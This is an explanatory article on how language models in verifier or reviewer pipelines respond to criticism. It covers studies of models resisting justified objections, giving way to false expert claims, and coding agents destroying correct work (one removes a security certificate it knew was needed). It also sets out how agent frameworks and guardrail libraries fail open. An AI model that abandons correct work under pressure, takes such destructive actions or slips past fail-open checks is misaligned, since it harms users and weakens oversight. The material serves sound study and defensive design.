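The group corrected 25.7 per cent of its initially wrong answers, compared with 11.0 per cent for the pipeline, but it also changed more correct answers to wrong ones. About 41 per cent of the group's attempts began with a wrong answer, against about 64 per cent of the pipeline's, as calculated from the published rates. These figures include retries, which happen only on problems the system has already failed, so they can't be compared directly with first-submission accuracy. Still, much of the group's advantage probably came from having better candidate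 answers before review.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment compared whole protocols. The pipeline and the group differ not only in who can block a submission but also in their prompts, what each agent remembers and how much the agents discuss. The group also used 54 per cent more tokens, and a pipeline given as many might have closed some of the gap.

The single agent with retries reached 78.8 per cent with less than an eighth of the pipeline's tokens. Yang and colleagues calculate that the group is cheaper per solved problem than the single agent only if one evaluator call costs as much as generating about a million tokens. That could be true if checking an answer means running a laboratory experiment.

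The evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, is a smaller source of doubt. When two other models graded the same submissions, their grades differed from its grades on 4 to 6 per cent of them, and on nearly 10 per cent of the pipeline's and group's answers to the hardest problems. Those rates are large compared with a lead of 4 points, but grading errors of this size are far too small to explain the difference in uptake.

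### Attempts to make the executor respond

To test whether it matters how criticism reaches the executor, Yang and colleagues changed the pipeline and reran it on all the problems. In one variant, the executor had to begin its reply by acknowledging the reviewer's comments and then give its revised answer.

Requiring the executor to acknowledge the criticism made the pipeline worse. Final accuracy fell from 85.2 to 82.5 per cent, and the share of wrong starting answers that remained unchanged rose from 48.8 to 79.2 per cent. Uptake fell from 33.6 per cent to 17.5 per cent according to the main text, or 20.0 per cent according to an appendix. Yang and colleagues suggest that the executor could easily comply by writing the sentence and then repeating its answer. They tried only one wording, and another might work better. Even so, such acknowledgements in a log are not evidence that the reviewer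 is having an effect.

In the other variant, the controller placed the criticism in the executor's main working context, beside the current candidate, instead of in the advice field. Final accuracy rose to 86.3 per cent, 3.8 points higher than with forced acknowledgement and 1.1 points higher than with the original pipeline.

Uptake, however, was only 22.7 or 24.7 per cent (the main text and the appendix differ again), which is higher than with forced acknowledgement but lower than in the original pipeline. The gain in accuracy is therefore hard to attribute to the executor changing rejected answers more often. Yang and colleagues suggest that the new arrangement resolved some problems before they led to a justified objection, which would leave a different and perhaps harder set of cases in the uptake figure. This is possible, but it also means that the experiment offers only weak support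 for the idea that executors act more readily on criticism when it is closer to their work. Yang and colleagues themselves call the evidence directional rather than causal.

Allowing more rounds of review helped by about the same amount. The pipeline then averaged 2.06 rounds of revision per problem instead of 1.17, and also reached 86.3 per cent. It used 557,000 tokens per problem, compared with 422,000 for the version with criticism in the working context.

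### A different model family reversed the ranking

Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 835 of the problems with Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model from Google, in the acting roles. The pipeline's executor changed its answer after 9.2 per cent of justified objections, while the group took up 74.2 per cent. Yet the pipeline solved 65.6 per cent of the problems and the group solved 58.7 per cent. The single agent with retries also beat the group, solving 60.5 per cent. The group needed 130 model calls per problem.

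A system can ignore nearly all of its reviewer's correct objections and still be the most accurate of those tested. The group's repair rate was again much higher (0.174 against 0.009), but only 38.3 per cent of its first submissions were correct, a lower rate than one model achieved with a single answer. For this weaker model, discussion seems to have done more harm than the extra repairs could offset. A designer choosing between protocols would need to measure both accuracy and uptake with the model that the system will use.

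### When ignoring criticism helps

In Tanveer's follow-up, every reviewer judged the same answers, which removes one difficulty in comparing protocols. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, solved 100 Omni-MATH problems once each and got 52 right. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each solution. If the reviewer rejected a solution, Flash-Lite received the solution and the criticism together and revised once.

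When the model reviewed its own work, it rejected 59 solutions, and 41 per cent of those rejections changed nothing. A reviewer from another model family, gpt-oss-20b, rejected 28, and 14 per cent of those rejections changed nothing. Final accuracy was 58 per cent with self-review and 64 per cent with the other reviewer.

The executor's tendency to keep its answers was sometimes useful. Self-review rejected 18 correct answers, and the executor kept 15 of them but changed the other three to wrong answers. This harm matters more in systems where the primary model readily changes its answers when criticized.

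When the rejection was justified, the executor changed its answer in 32 of 41 cases (78 per cent) after self-review and in 24 of 27 (89 per cent) after criticism from gpt-oss-20b. The rate in the pipeline of Yang and colleagues was only 33.6 per cent. The reason for the difference is uncertain, because Tanveer used different models and only 100 problems. It may matter that this executor had no planner between it and the reviewer, and that its only explicit task was to revise. The result still shows that a pipeline can act on most of the justified criticism from a separate reviewer.

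The executor also responded differently to good and bad criticism. After self-review, it changed its answer 78 per cent of the time when the criticism was justified, but only 17 per cent of the time when it was not. The difference was smaller in Yang and colleagues' pipeline, where the figures were 33.6 and 19.9 per cent. Leaving the final decision to the primary model is useful to the extent that the model can tell justified criticism from unjustified. If it ignored both kinds equally often, the system would do as well by discarding the same share of rejections at random.

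### What a rejection needs to contain

Researchers had noticed this resistance earlier. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that models often fail to incorporate external feedback. It ruled out the model's confidence, its familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as explanations, but did not find the cause. Changing how the model sampled its answers helped only modestly. Agents on longer tasks also ignore useful evidence. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure in 72 per cent of failed runs, and in 88 per cent of those runs no agent acted on it.

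A rejection can also fail because it doesn't tell the primary model enough. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, studied this in November with coding agents. Their benchmark gives an agent 20 successive requests on the same software project and checks its work with hidden tests. When the agent submitted faulty work as complete, the researchers returned it to that point and tried three kinds of message:

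- A bare rejection stated that external verification had failed and told the agent to fix the code and submit again.
- A named rejection added the identifiers of the tests that had failed.
- A repeated rejection sent the bare message again after every failed repair, up to eight times in all.

| Share of faulty submissions repaired | GPT-5.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rejection, once | 30.0% | 29.5% |
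| Failed tests named, once | 46.4% | 46.8% |
| Bare rejection, three rounds | 44.3% | 48.2% |
| Bare rejection, eight rounds | 53.9% | 58.7% |

Naming the failed tests once had about as much effect as three rounds of insisting on the rejection. A name such as "test_argument_decorator" points to the faulty part of the program, whereas a bare rejection leaves the agent to search for a mistake it has already overlooked. After the fourth round, each further repetition added at most about 2 points.

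Unlike the executor, the coding agents did not tend to stand by their answers. When Cuadron and Gupta deliberately rejected correct work, GPT-5.6 resubmitted it unchanged only 1.4 per cent of the time. When the agents' work was wrong, they had trouble finding the fault. The reviewer in the mathematics pipeline wrote a diagnosis and a proposed fix, but the executor often disregarded both. More detailed feedback would therefore help the coding agents more than it would help the executor.

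Naming the failed tests mattered even more when the repair began in a new conversation, without the agent's memory of writing the code. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5 per cent of its faulty submissions when the tests were named, 16.8 per cent after one bare rejection and 28.8 per cent after four. For GPT-6.1 Sol the figures were 37.1, 12.6 and 14.4 per cent. But agents that knew which tests had failed changed more code, and about 12 per cent of their repair rounds broke something that had previously worked, compared with 7.2 and 4.9 per cent after a bare rejection.

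The verdicts in this study came from hidden tests written by the projects' own developers, which makes them much more reliable than a model's opinion. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models to judge whether finished code was correct, the models were right 53 per cent of the time. A model acting as verifier could report a fault just as precisely, but the fault often wouldn't exist.

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested in more detail which parts of a rejection help a model fix its plan. Two small open models had to plan a few commands to win a simple text adventure, and a program rejected plans containing an impossible command. With four attempts and only the raw error message, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B won 14 of 50 games and Llama-3.1-8B won 8. Adding exactly where the plan failed and which command caused the failure hardly helped, with the models winning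 18 and 9. When the program also listed the commands that were possible at that point, they won 36 and 29.

It made little difference whether the information came as prose or in a structured format. In a smaller test on 15 games with the raw message, neither model won more games with eight attempts than with four. The coding agents did gain from repeated bare rejections, perhaps because they could run the code and investigate between attempts.

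A list of possible commands is an unusually helpful hint in a game that takes only a few moves to win, and most verifiers can't produce anything like it. A test suite, for example, can report the expected and actual outputs, but it can't list every correct program.

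## Experiments in which the primary model gives way

A primary model that makes the final decision can ignore a correct objection from the verifier, but it can also drop a correct answer because of a mistaken objection. A single model can make both errors on the same set of questions. A revision is harmful if it changes a right answer to a wrong one, and beneficial if it does the reverse. Asking the primary model to reconsider lets the verifier influence the answer without deciding it.

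### An assistant that always disagrees

In November, Tang and Lin measured both kinds of revision on 1,989 yes/no questions, each accompanied by an excerpt meant to settle it. Of these, 890 came from medical research, 299 were scientific claims and 800 concerned contracts. Each model answered once, and the researchers stored that answer. They then asked the model to reconsider in three contexts, keeping the question, the excerpt and the first answer the same:

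- Neutral reflection only asked the model to think again, using the excerpt.
- Anonymous disagreement added that another assistant had given the opposite answer.
- Expert disagreement also described that assistant as specialised in the field.

The other assistant did not exist. The prompt gave the opposite answer without reasons, so the model had no new information about the question.

Expert disagreement lowered the accuracy of all five models in the main study. The two columns before the last compare how many times more likely each model was to change a wrong answer than a right one with the ratio it needed to break even. That break-even ratio is the *a*/(1 − *a*) derived earlier.

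| Model | Right at first | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Ratio | Ratio needed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0% | 16.9% | 28.2% | 1.7 | 6.7 | −11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 23.3% | 26.1% | 1.1 | 5.8 | −16.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | 10.2% | 22.6% | 2.2 | 8.7 | −6.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 15.5% | 62.0% | 4.0 | 4.9 | −2.3 |
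| Mistral-7B | 87.7% | 11.4% | 65.6% | 5.8 | 7.1 | −1.9 |

GPT-4o-mini changed its wrong answers at a higher rate than its right ones, but the difference was too small to prevent a net loss. Over 1,986 usable trials, it corrected 73 wrong answers and replaced 292 right answers with wrong ones. It also kept 72 per cent of its wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest net loss because it changed right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. The two small open models, Llama and Mistral, came much closer to correcting as many answers as they spoiled.

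Calling the source "specialized" caused only part of the harm. GPT-4o-mini changed 3.4 per cent of its answers after neutral reflection, 11.5 per cent after anonymous disagreement and 18.4 per cent after expert disagreement, and the label alone lowered its accuracy by 5.2 points. Claude Sonnet 4 also changed more answers after expert disagreement, but its accuracy was about the same as after anonymous disagreement, which had already led it to abandon 22 per cent of its right answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed fewer answers under the expert label and was 2.4 points more accurate. The number of changed answers therefore doesn't measure how much harm a label does.

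Tang and Lin padded these prompts to similar lengths with filler sentences, which could have affected the comparison. In another test, they removed the filler and gave the anonymous and expert sources the same two-sentence argument. The expert label still raised reversals by 4.4 to 5.6 points in three commercial models and by an average of 2.0 points in four newer ones.

Arguments could sharply reduce accuracy. With an expert label and an argument, GPT-4o-mini corrected 70 per cent of its wrong answers but abandoned 27.7 per cent of its right ones. Since it had started with 91.8 per cent right, its accuracy fell by 19.7 points. GPT-4o-mini had written the arguments itself, under instructions to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned.

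Newer models did better, but not all did well. On 250 questions with no arguments, GPT-5.6-terra lost 8.8 points under expert disagreement and Grok 4.5 lost 4.8. Claude Opus 4.8 was the only model to exceed its required ratio (11.0 against 8.3). It did so by changing very few answers; it made three correct answers wrong and corrected four.

### The same model with a more selective critic

These losses are larger than an ordinary verifier would cause, because the imaginary assistant objected to every answer. Its recall and false rejection rate were therefore both 100 per cent, and its objections carried no information about which answers were wrong. A real verifier should object to wrong answers more often than to right ones, which makes the primary model's task easier.

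Suppose GPT-4o-mini were paired with the verifier from the earlier example, which has a recall of 0.7 and a false rejection rate of 0.1, and responded to each objection as it did to the expert. Out of 1,000 answers, 870 would be right and 130 wrong. The verifier would reject 87 of the right answers and 91 of the wrong ones. The model would change about 15 of the right answers to wrong ones and correct about 26 of the wrong ones, so its accuracy would rise from 87.0 to 88.1 per cent.

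That is a gain, but a small one relative to what the verifier found, because the model would keep about 65 wrong answers that the verifier had correctly rejected. If the controller instead withheld rejected answers and requested new ones until one passed, about 95 per cent of the delivered answers would be right, assuming that all the questions were equally hard. Letting the primary model decide would protect most of the 87 right answers from the verifier's mistakes, but it would also override most of the verifier's correct objections.

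The calculation assumes that the model's reactions would stay the same, but they might not. Real reviewers give reasons, which can make a model more compliant. Many reviewers also have a false rejection rate well above 10 per cent. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judged that correct code failed its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts could make them more critical of correct code.

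### A reviewer that found most of the errors

In Tanveer's experiment, Flash-Lite revised its rejected solutions to 100 mathematics problems, and the reviewers did give reasons. Tanveer chose moderately difficult problems with plain numerical answers, so a program could grade them exactly. The three reviewers were Flash-Lite itself, gpt-oss-20b (from another model family), and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems.

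| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| Flash-Lite (self-review) | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

Self-review found far more errors than gpt-oss-20b did, but its six-point gain was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Tanveer attributes the small gain to poor targeting, since self-review rejected 35 per cent of the right answers and made 6.6 rejections for each correction, compared with 2.3 for gpt-oss-20b.

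However, targeting explains only half of the six-point gap between the two reviewers. Self-review spoiled three more answers and corrected three fewer, despite making 14 more justified rejections. After 23 of its 41 justified rejections, Flash-Lite replaced one wrong answer with another. *Detection Without Correction* found such wrong-to-wrong revisions to be common across models. They leave accuracy unchanged, so detecting the error achieves nothing. gpt-oss-20b may have given more useful criticism, or it may have noticed errors that were easier to fix. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

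The experiment also cannot show that the difference in model family caused the result. Tanveer tested only one reviewer of each kind, and gpt-oss-20b may simply be better at this sort of mathematics. Its lead over self-review in final accuracy could also be chance (*p* = 0.238), but the difference in false rejections is far too large to be chance. Tanveer calls gpt-oss-20b the cheaper model, but the whole pipeline used more tokens per problem with it (3,511) than with self-review (2,207). Because gpt-oss-20b corrected more answers, it used slightly fewer tokens per additional right answer than self-review did, about 24,000.

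A usage limit also cut off 16 per cent of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, and the controller counted these as approvals. With complete reviews, the model might have caught more errors, but it might also have rejected more right answers, so its nearly perfect record on false rejections probably makes it look slightly better than it is.

Llama-3.1-8B approved almost every solution. In one case it praised a solution that gave 6 when the right answer was 133, and restated the reasoning in polished language. It rejected only two solutions, both wrong, and Flash-Lite changed neither answer. The review stage doubled the number of tokens and had no effect on the results.

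### How stubbornness can hide a poor reviewer

Self-review rejected 18 right answers. The executor spoiled three of them, and the other 15 survived only because it tended not to change its answers. Counting only the three spoiled answers therefore makes self-review look safer than it was.

One of the three spoiled answers came from a problem about counting circles through sets of points. The correct answer was 17. The reviewer objected that the 17 sets might not give 17 different circles, and cited the nine-point circle, a real theorem about triangles that did not apply as the reviewer claimed. The executor accepted the objection and changed its answer to 7. The objection was specific and used the right vocabulary, which made it hard to distinguish from a good one.

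All three revisions that followed a false rejection made the answer wrong, which was inevitable because any change to the only correct number gives a wrong one. How often the executor complies matters more. If it had complied with all 18 false rejections and corrected the same nine wrong answers, final accuracy would have been 43 per cent, nine points lower than with no review. At 50 per cent compliance, the reviewer would spoil as many answers as it corrected.

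An operator could cross that line without changing the reviewer, by switching to a primary model that follows instructions more readily. The damage would then appear to come from the new model. To notice the problem before switching, the operator would have to record how many right answers the reviewer rejects, including those the primary model keeps despite the rejection.

### Agreement and rank

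Systems with several reviewers put more pressure on the primary model, especially when all the reviewers agree. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested this in June with four small open models and 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered a question, saw the answers of six simulated peers without any reasons, and answered again.

When three of the six peers chose the right answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one, the models abandoned 15.6 per cent of their right answers and corrected 32.7 per cent of their wrong ones. The share of right answers abandoned rose to 62.9 per cent when all six peers chose the same wrong answer, while the share of wrong answers corrected rose only to 51.5 per cent when all six were right. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct.

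The baseline exaggerates this difference because the right answer already had more support than any other among the split peers, which would tend to reduce harmful revisions and increase beneficial ones in the baseline. The questions that the models first got wrong were probably harder too, so a fairer comparison uses only those questions. On them, the models followed a unanimous group about equally often whether it was right or wrong, switching to the peers' answer 56.8 per cent of the time when it was wrong and 51.5 per cent when it was right.

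The averages also hide large differences between models. Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5 per cent of its right answers when its peers were unanimously wrong and corrected 98.2 per cent of its wrong answers when they were right, so it almost always adopted the group's answer. Gemma-2-9B gave up 18.4 per cent and corrected 5.0 per cent. Under the same written rule, adding more reviewers would give the panel almost complete control over Qwen's answers and very little over Gemma's.

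Rank had a smaller effect than agreement. When the peers were split and one of them had a title such as "team leader" or "research director", harmful revisions rose from 15.6 to 20.6 per cent and beneficial revisions fell from 32.7 to 30.4 per cent. In another test, the titled peers all backed one answer and the ordinary peers another. Raising the number of titled peers from one to five increased switches to their answer by about 30 percentage points when it was right and 28 when it was wrong, so the titles didn't help the models tell which answer was correct.

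The kind of authority matters as well. *Belief in Authority* (2026) found that roles suggesting expertise or personal standing had more influence than roles suggesting formal power. Agents with those roles tended to hold their positions while ordinary agents gave way. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) tested four levels of stated expertise on scientific, legal and medical questions, and misleading endorsements did more damage as the level rose, according to Tang and Lin's summary. In *EAIR* (2026), reviewers in a simulated company received the same wrong conclusion from a vice-president, a senior lawyer, an intern or an agent with no title. The difference between the vice-president and the intern was largest for reviewers assigned to write the report, who skipped more of the evidence when the conclusion came from the vice-president.

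In Tang and Lin's tests, adding that the expert "may be wrong" cut Claude Sonnet 4's reversals from 7.8 to 1.4 per cent, while mentioning a good track record raised Grok 4.5's from 8.0 to 12.0 per cent. Paying attention to a source's described reliability is sensible if the description is true, but in most pipelines a programmer writes the description before anyone has measured the verifier. Calling the verifier a "senior security reviewer" in the prompt could make the primary model more likely to accept its mistakes without making the verifier any better at security.

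### Why a model can be both stubborn and compliant

An earlier experiment suggests how a model can resist good criticism and accept bad criticism. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told it which answer a second model had chosen and how accurate that model was, from 50 to 100 per cent, although no second model existed.

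When the advice contradicted its first answer, Gemma changed that answer 85.0 per cent of the time if the prompt hid it and 39.2 per cent of the time if the prompt showed it. Showing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it, even when the adviser offered no opinion. The researchers call this a choice-supportive bias, after a similar tendency in people.

Gemma also gave contrary advice too much weight. When its first answer was hidden, its confidence fell 2.6 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. When the answer was visible, the figure was 2.0, after allowing for the boost from seeing it. Advice that agreed with the model had roughly the correct effect. With its first answer hidden, unless its initial confidence was above about 77 per cent, Gemma usually followed even contrary advice that was right half the time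 on a two-way question, which is no better than guessing.

GPT-4o showed the same two tendencies. If they persist in current models, which failure is more common could depend on whether the controller shows the primary model its own draft. Including the draft beside the objection would make the model more likely to stand by its answer, whereas sending only the question and the objection would make it more likely to give way. This may partly explain why compliance varies so much between pipelines.

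### Attempts to make revision more selective

Telling a model to think harder before it revises doesn't reliably improve its choices. In experiments by Qu and colleagues, it made models more reluctant to revise but no better at recognising a good objection. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut harmful revisions from 63.9 to 36.5 per cent when peers were unanimously wrong, but it also cut beneficial revisions from 52.7 to 32.5 per cent when peers were unanimously right. A final request to reflect on the whole conversation reduced both kinds of revision by nearly the same amounts as step-by-step reasoning did.

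Tang and Lin had more success with an instruction to revise only if the excerpt itself supported the change. When the expert gave no reasons, the instruction reduced harmful revisions across three commercial models from 171 to 76, and beneficial revisions rose from 39 to 45 according to the domain-by-domain counts. The models still made more harmful revisions than beneficial ones. When the expert gave an argument, the instruction significantly reduced harmful revisions in only one of seven models, Claude Sonnet 4, from 24.7 to 20.2 per cent. An argument that cites the excerpt can make it seem to support a wrong answer.

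In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) had five Gemini models list their main claims, the checks behind each one and their confidence in it before they saw any complaints. When a complaint arrived, the model consulted its list. If it had been confident and the complaint was vague, it kept the work and asked which case had failed. If the complaint was specific, it investigated.

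The critic in these tests was a simulated user, but a controller could use the same procedure before passing on a verifier's verdict. Without the list, a complaint that named no fault lowered the models' confidence about as much for correct parts of a program as for faulty ones. The models reversed their judgement on 12.2 per cent of the requirements that the code met, compared with 0.02 per cent when they had the list. The rule for vague complaints almost guarantees the lower figure, so the tests with valid corrections are more informative.

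In one of those tests, across the five models, 75 good reports received mistaken criticism and 25 flawed ones received a valid correction. Without a list, the models spoiled 54.7 per cent of the good reports and fixed 96 per cent of the flawed ones. With a list written before they read the criticism, they spoiled 12.0 per cent and fixed 92 per cent. When they wrote the list after reading the criticism, they still spoiled 45.3 per cent of the good reports. Bui suggests that by then they were adjusting their account of the evidence to fit the criticism. The strongest model, Gemini 4.0 Argon, had little to gain from the list, since it spoiled none of its 15 good reports without it and one with it.

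Giving way can do more harm when the primary model can act. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave agents 365 tasks in which the work was already correct and a later message falsely blamed it for a problem. The agents could not access the facts needed to check the accusation, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. The 14 models, all running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, damaged the work in anywhere from 12.5 per cent of runs (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.1 per cent (MiniMax-M2.7). Accusations from someone in authority did more harm than those that relied on urgency or supposed evidence.

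In one task, an infrastructure leader blamed a website's security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol found that no replacement existed and recognised that removing the current certificate would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway. When stronger models caused damage, they had often already found the evidence that should have stopped them, so better reasoning about an objection does not guarantee a better action.

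Mao and colleagues then tried to prevent such damage in GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, which together had damaged the work in 41.9 per cent of runs. Instructing the models to demand new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work reduced this to 13.2 per cent. A gate in the surrounding program that blocked irreversible actions when the transcript showed signs of a false confession or neglected evidence reduced it to 10.8 per cent. But every accusation in the test was false, so a program that blocked all changes would have scored perfectly. The results therefore don't show how many justified repairs either safeguard would prevent.

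## What agent frameworks do with an unresolved rejection

Mao and colleagues wrote their own gate for irreversible actions. Most developers instead build agents on a framework, a library that supplies the usual parts of a controller, such as loops, retries and places to attach a check. If the verifier still rejects the output after the last step, the framework's defaults determine what the user gets, unless the developer has changed them. In several popular frameworks, the primary model's output goes ahead. Settings with names like `max_iterations` and `on_fail` control this, and a developer can easily leave them unchanged without realizing that they amount to a precedence rule.

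### Loops that return the last draft

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) includes LoopAgent, which runs a list of agents repeatedly. According to Google's *Loop template workflow agent*, the loop ends when it reaches `max_iterations` or when an agent sends a stop signal. Google calls this signal "escalation", although it doesn't pass the case to anyone.

In Google's main example, agents write a short story. One agent writes a first draft, then a critic and a refiner run in a loop up to five times. The critic either asks for improvements or replies "No major issues found." The refiner should end the loop if it receives that exact phrase. Otherwise, it revises the story and overwrites the old version.

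If the critic objects all five times, the refiner writes another version after the fifth objection, the loop ends, and the program delivers a draft that the critic has never seen. A shorter example on the same page runs the writer first and the critic second, so the critic sees the last draft, but its final objection has no effect.

According to Google's *Class LoopAgent*, a developer can place another agent after the loop to react to its result. That agent could run the critic once more and stop the program if the critic objects. In ADK 2.0 for Python and Go, more flexible designs have superseded LoopAgent, including graphs in which the developer defines each path. The developer still has to decide what happens after a final rejection.

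DSPy, a library for building programs out of model calls, has a module called BestOfN that makes up to *N* attempts and scores each one. According to DSPy's *Output Refinement*, it returns the first attempt that passes a threshold or, if none does, the one with the highest score. A related module, Refine, adds feedback between attempts. In one of DSPy's examples, Refine makes three attempts at a question, and a judge model scores each answer 1 if it is factual and 0 if not. If the judge rejects all three, the highest score is 0, and the user still receives one of the rejected answers.

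Returning the best attempt is sensible in another of DSPy's examples, which asks for a summary of about 75 words. A 95-word summary scores below the threshold but is better than nothing. Returning a failed attempt makes much less sense with a yes/no judge. The `fail_count` setting does not help, because it limits how many errors the module tolerates while running, and a rejection does not count as an error.

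LangGraph, a library for building agents as graphs of connected steps, instead raises an error when a graph uses up its maximum number of steps, according to LangChain's *GraphRecursionError*, so a revision loop with no other exit returns nothing. Developers can increase `recursion_limit`, as LangChain explains, but this only postpones the error.

The step limit doesn't help if the developer has built another exit. A counter that sends the draft to the user after three rounds would take effect long before most graphs ran out of steps. A graph also doesn't have to check revisions. In a 2025 LangGraph tutorial from LangChain, a joke that fails a quality gate goes through an improvement step and a polishing step, then to the user without another check.

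The harm from returning the last draft depends on how failures are distributed across tasks. The earlier primary model is right 90 per cent of the time, and the verifier has a recall of 0.7 and a false rejection rate of 0.1. With three drafts allowed, only about 4 tasks in 1,000 end in a third rejection if all tasks are equally hard and the verdicts are independent. Returning the last draft for those 4 tasks adds about 2 errors to the 36 that the verifier approved.

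Now suppose the model always succeeds on 900 tasks and always fails on the other 100. The verifier rejects all three drafts on about 34 of the impossible tasks. If the framework returns the last draft anyway, users receive 100 wrong answers, as many as they would without a verifier. If it abstains on those tasks, they receive about 66. Real tasks fall between these extremes, but Iyengar's small model almost never solved about a third of its mathematics problems, so the second case is plausible.

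### Missing verdicts that count as approval

OpenAI's Guardrails library adds checks, such as those for personal data or banned content, to a program that calls a model. When a check finds a violation, it raises an exception and blocks execution by default, according to OpenAI's *Tripwires*. When a check fails to run, the program by default continues as though the check had found nothing, according to the November 2025 version of OpenAI's *Quickstart*.

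The example given of such a failure is an invalid model name. A developer who misspelled the checking model's name could therefore have a guardrail that never blocks anything, in an application that otherwise seems to work.

OpenAI calls this default "Fail-Safe Mode". The program continues when a check breaks, though the name could easily suggest that it stops. Developers can make it stop by setting `raise_guardrail_errors=True`, which turns on "Fail-Secure Mode". Failing open is reasonable for a minor check, but the setting applies to the whole client, so minor and essential checks are treated the same way.

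OpenAI's Agents SDK guide *Guardrails and human review* recommends failing closed for riskier work. It tells developers of authorised cybersecurity agents to do this if a review times out or becomes unavailable.

Unreadable verdicts can have the same effect as missing ones. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) mentions an October hackathon entry that recorded the checker's reply as "clean" when it was not valid JSON, the structured format the program expected. Anyone who could get the checker to answer in ordinary prose would have got past it.

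### Checks that finish after the action

A framework can enforce a rejection after the rejected action has already happened. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, can check the user's request before the main agent starts. By default, however, OpenAI says the check runs alongside the model and its tool calls. If the check finds a problem, it raises an error, but a tool may already have run by then.

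Suppose a support agent can cancel orders, and a customer asks it to cancel somebody else's. The agent calls the cancellation tool after two seconds, and the check returns a rejection after three. The error stops the run, but the order is already cancelled.

Setting `runInParallel` to false makes the agent wait for the checks to finish. OpenAI recommends this when starting the main agent would be too expensive or risky, and recommends parallel checks when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work. Checks on the reply involve the same trade-off. OpenAI's code samples for the Guardrails library include one labeled "Streaming (fast)", which shows the reply while the checks run, and one labeled "Blocking (slow)", which finishes the checks first. With streaming, a user may read an offending sentence before the program withdraws it.

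In the Agents SDK, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the agent that writes the final answer. If a manager agent passes a refund to a billing agent, an input check attached to the billing agent doesn't run, though a developer might expect it to. OpenAI therefore advises putting the check next to the tool that has the side effect.

Developers can set `needsApproval` to true for sensitive tools. The run then pauses before the tool call and resumes once the application has approved or rejected the call. OpenAI's sample program demonstrates this by approving every pending call automatically, so a developer who copied it unchanged would leave sensitive calls unchecked.

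### Verdicts that the program does not enforce

The Guardrails AI library runs validators on a model's text. Its `on_fail` setting determines what happens when validation fails, and the default is `noop`, short for "no operation". In an example from Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions*, a validator finds a name and an email address in a sentence, and the library records the failure but returns the sentence unchanged. A program using the library can check that record and stop, but if it reads only the text, it will publish the email address.

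This default is fine for a trial, but it can mislead a developer who assumes that an installed validator blocks the output it rejects. The alternatives include `exception`, which raises an error, `refrain`, which returns nothing, `reask`, which requests a new output, and `fix`, which edits the text if the validator supports it. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* recommends exceptions as applications become more complex, because they let the developer handle each kind of failure differently.

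In other frameworks, the verdict goes to the primary model as text. In Google's story example, only the refiner has the tool that ends the loop, and only its instructions keep it from using that tool while the critic still objects. If the refiner ends the loop early, the story goes out despite the objection. Google also suggests designing the critic to send the stop signal itself, which would take the decision away from the refiner.

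By default, OpenAI's Guardrails library treats a failed check on a tool call as binding for that call but advisory for the rest of the run. It blocks the call, but the agent continues and can explain the problem to the user. The agent could also try to reach the same goal with another tool or different arguments, which is one reason to limit the number of denials, as some coding agents do. Setting `block_on_tool_violations=True` halts the run when a check fails.

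| Tool | Default after a final rejection | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| ADK LoopAgent | The loop ends and the latest draft stands | A further check after the loop |
| DSPy BestOfN | Returns the highest-scoring attempt, even below the threshold | A test of the score in the developer's own code |
| LangGraph | Raises an error at the step limit, unless the graph has another exit | The graph's paths; `recursion_limit` only allows more steps |
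| OpenAI Agents SDK, input check | Raises an error, possibly after a tool has run | `runInParallel: false` |
| OpenAI Guardrails, violation in text | Raises an exception | The developer can suppress it |
| OpenAI Guardrails, violation in a tool call | Blocks the call and lets the agent continue | `block_on_tool_violations=True` |
| OpenAI Guardrails, check fails to run | Counts as no violation | `raise_guardrail_errors=True` |
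| Guardrails AI | Returns the text unchanged and records the failure | `on_fail` |

### The same loop with and without a veto

The following loop has two of these faults:

```
draft = primary(task)
repeat 3 times:
    reply = verifier(task, draft)
    if "REJECT" not in reply:
        return draft
    draft = primary(task, draft, reply)
return draft
```

An empty or garbled reply counts as approval, because it doesn't contain the word "REJECT". After the third rejection, the primary model writes a fourth draft, and the last line returns it unchecked.

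A corrected version accepts only an explicit approval:

```
draft = primary(task)
for round in 1, 2, 3:
    verdict = verifier(task, draft)
    if verdict is missing or unreadable:
        return NoAnswer("no usable verdict")
    if verdict.status == "ACCEPT":
        return Answer(draft)
    if round < 3:
        draft = primary(task, draft, verdict.reasons)
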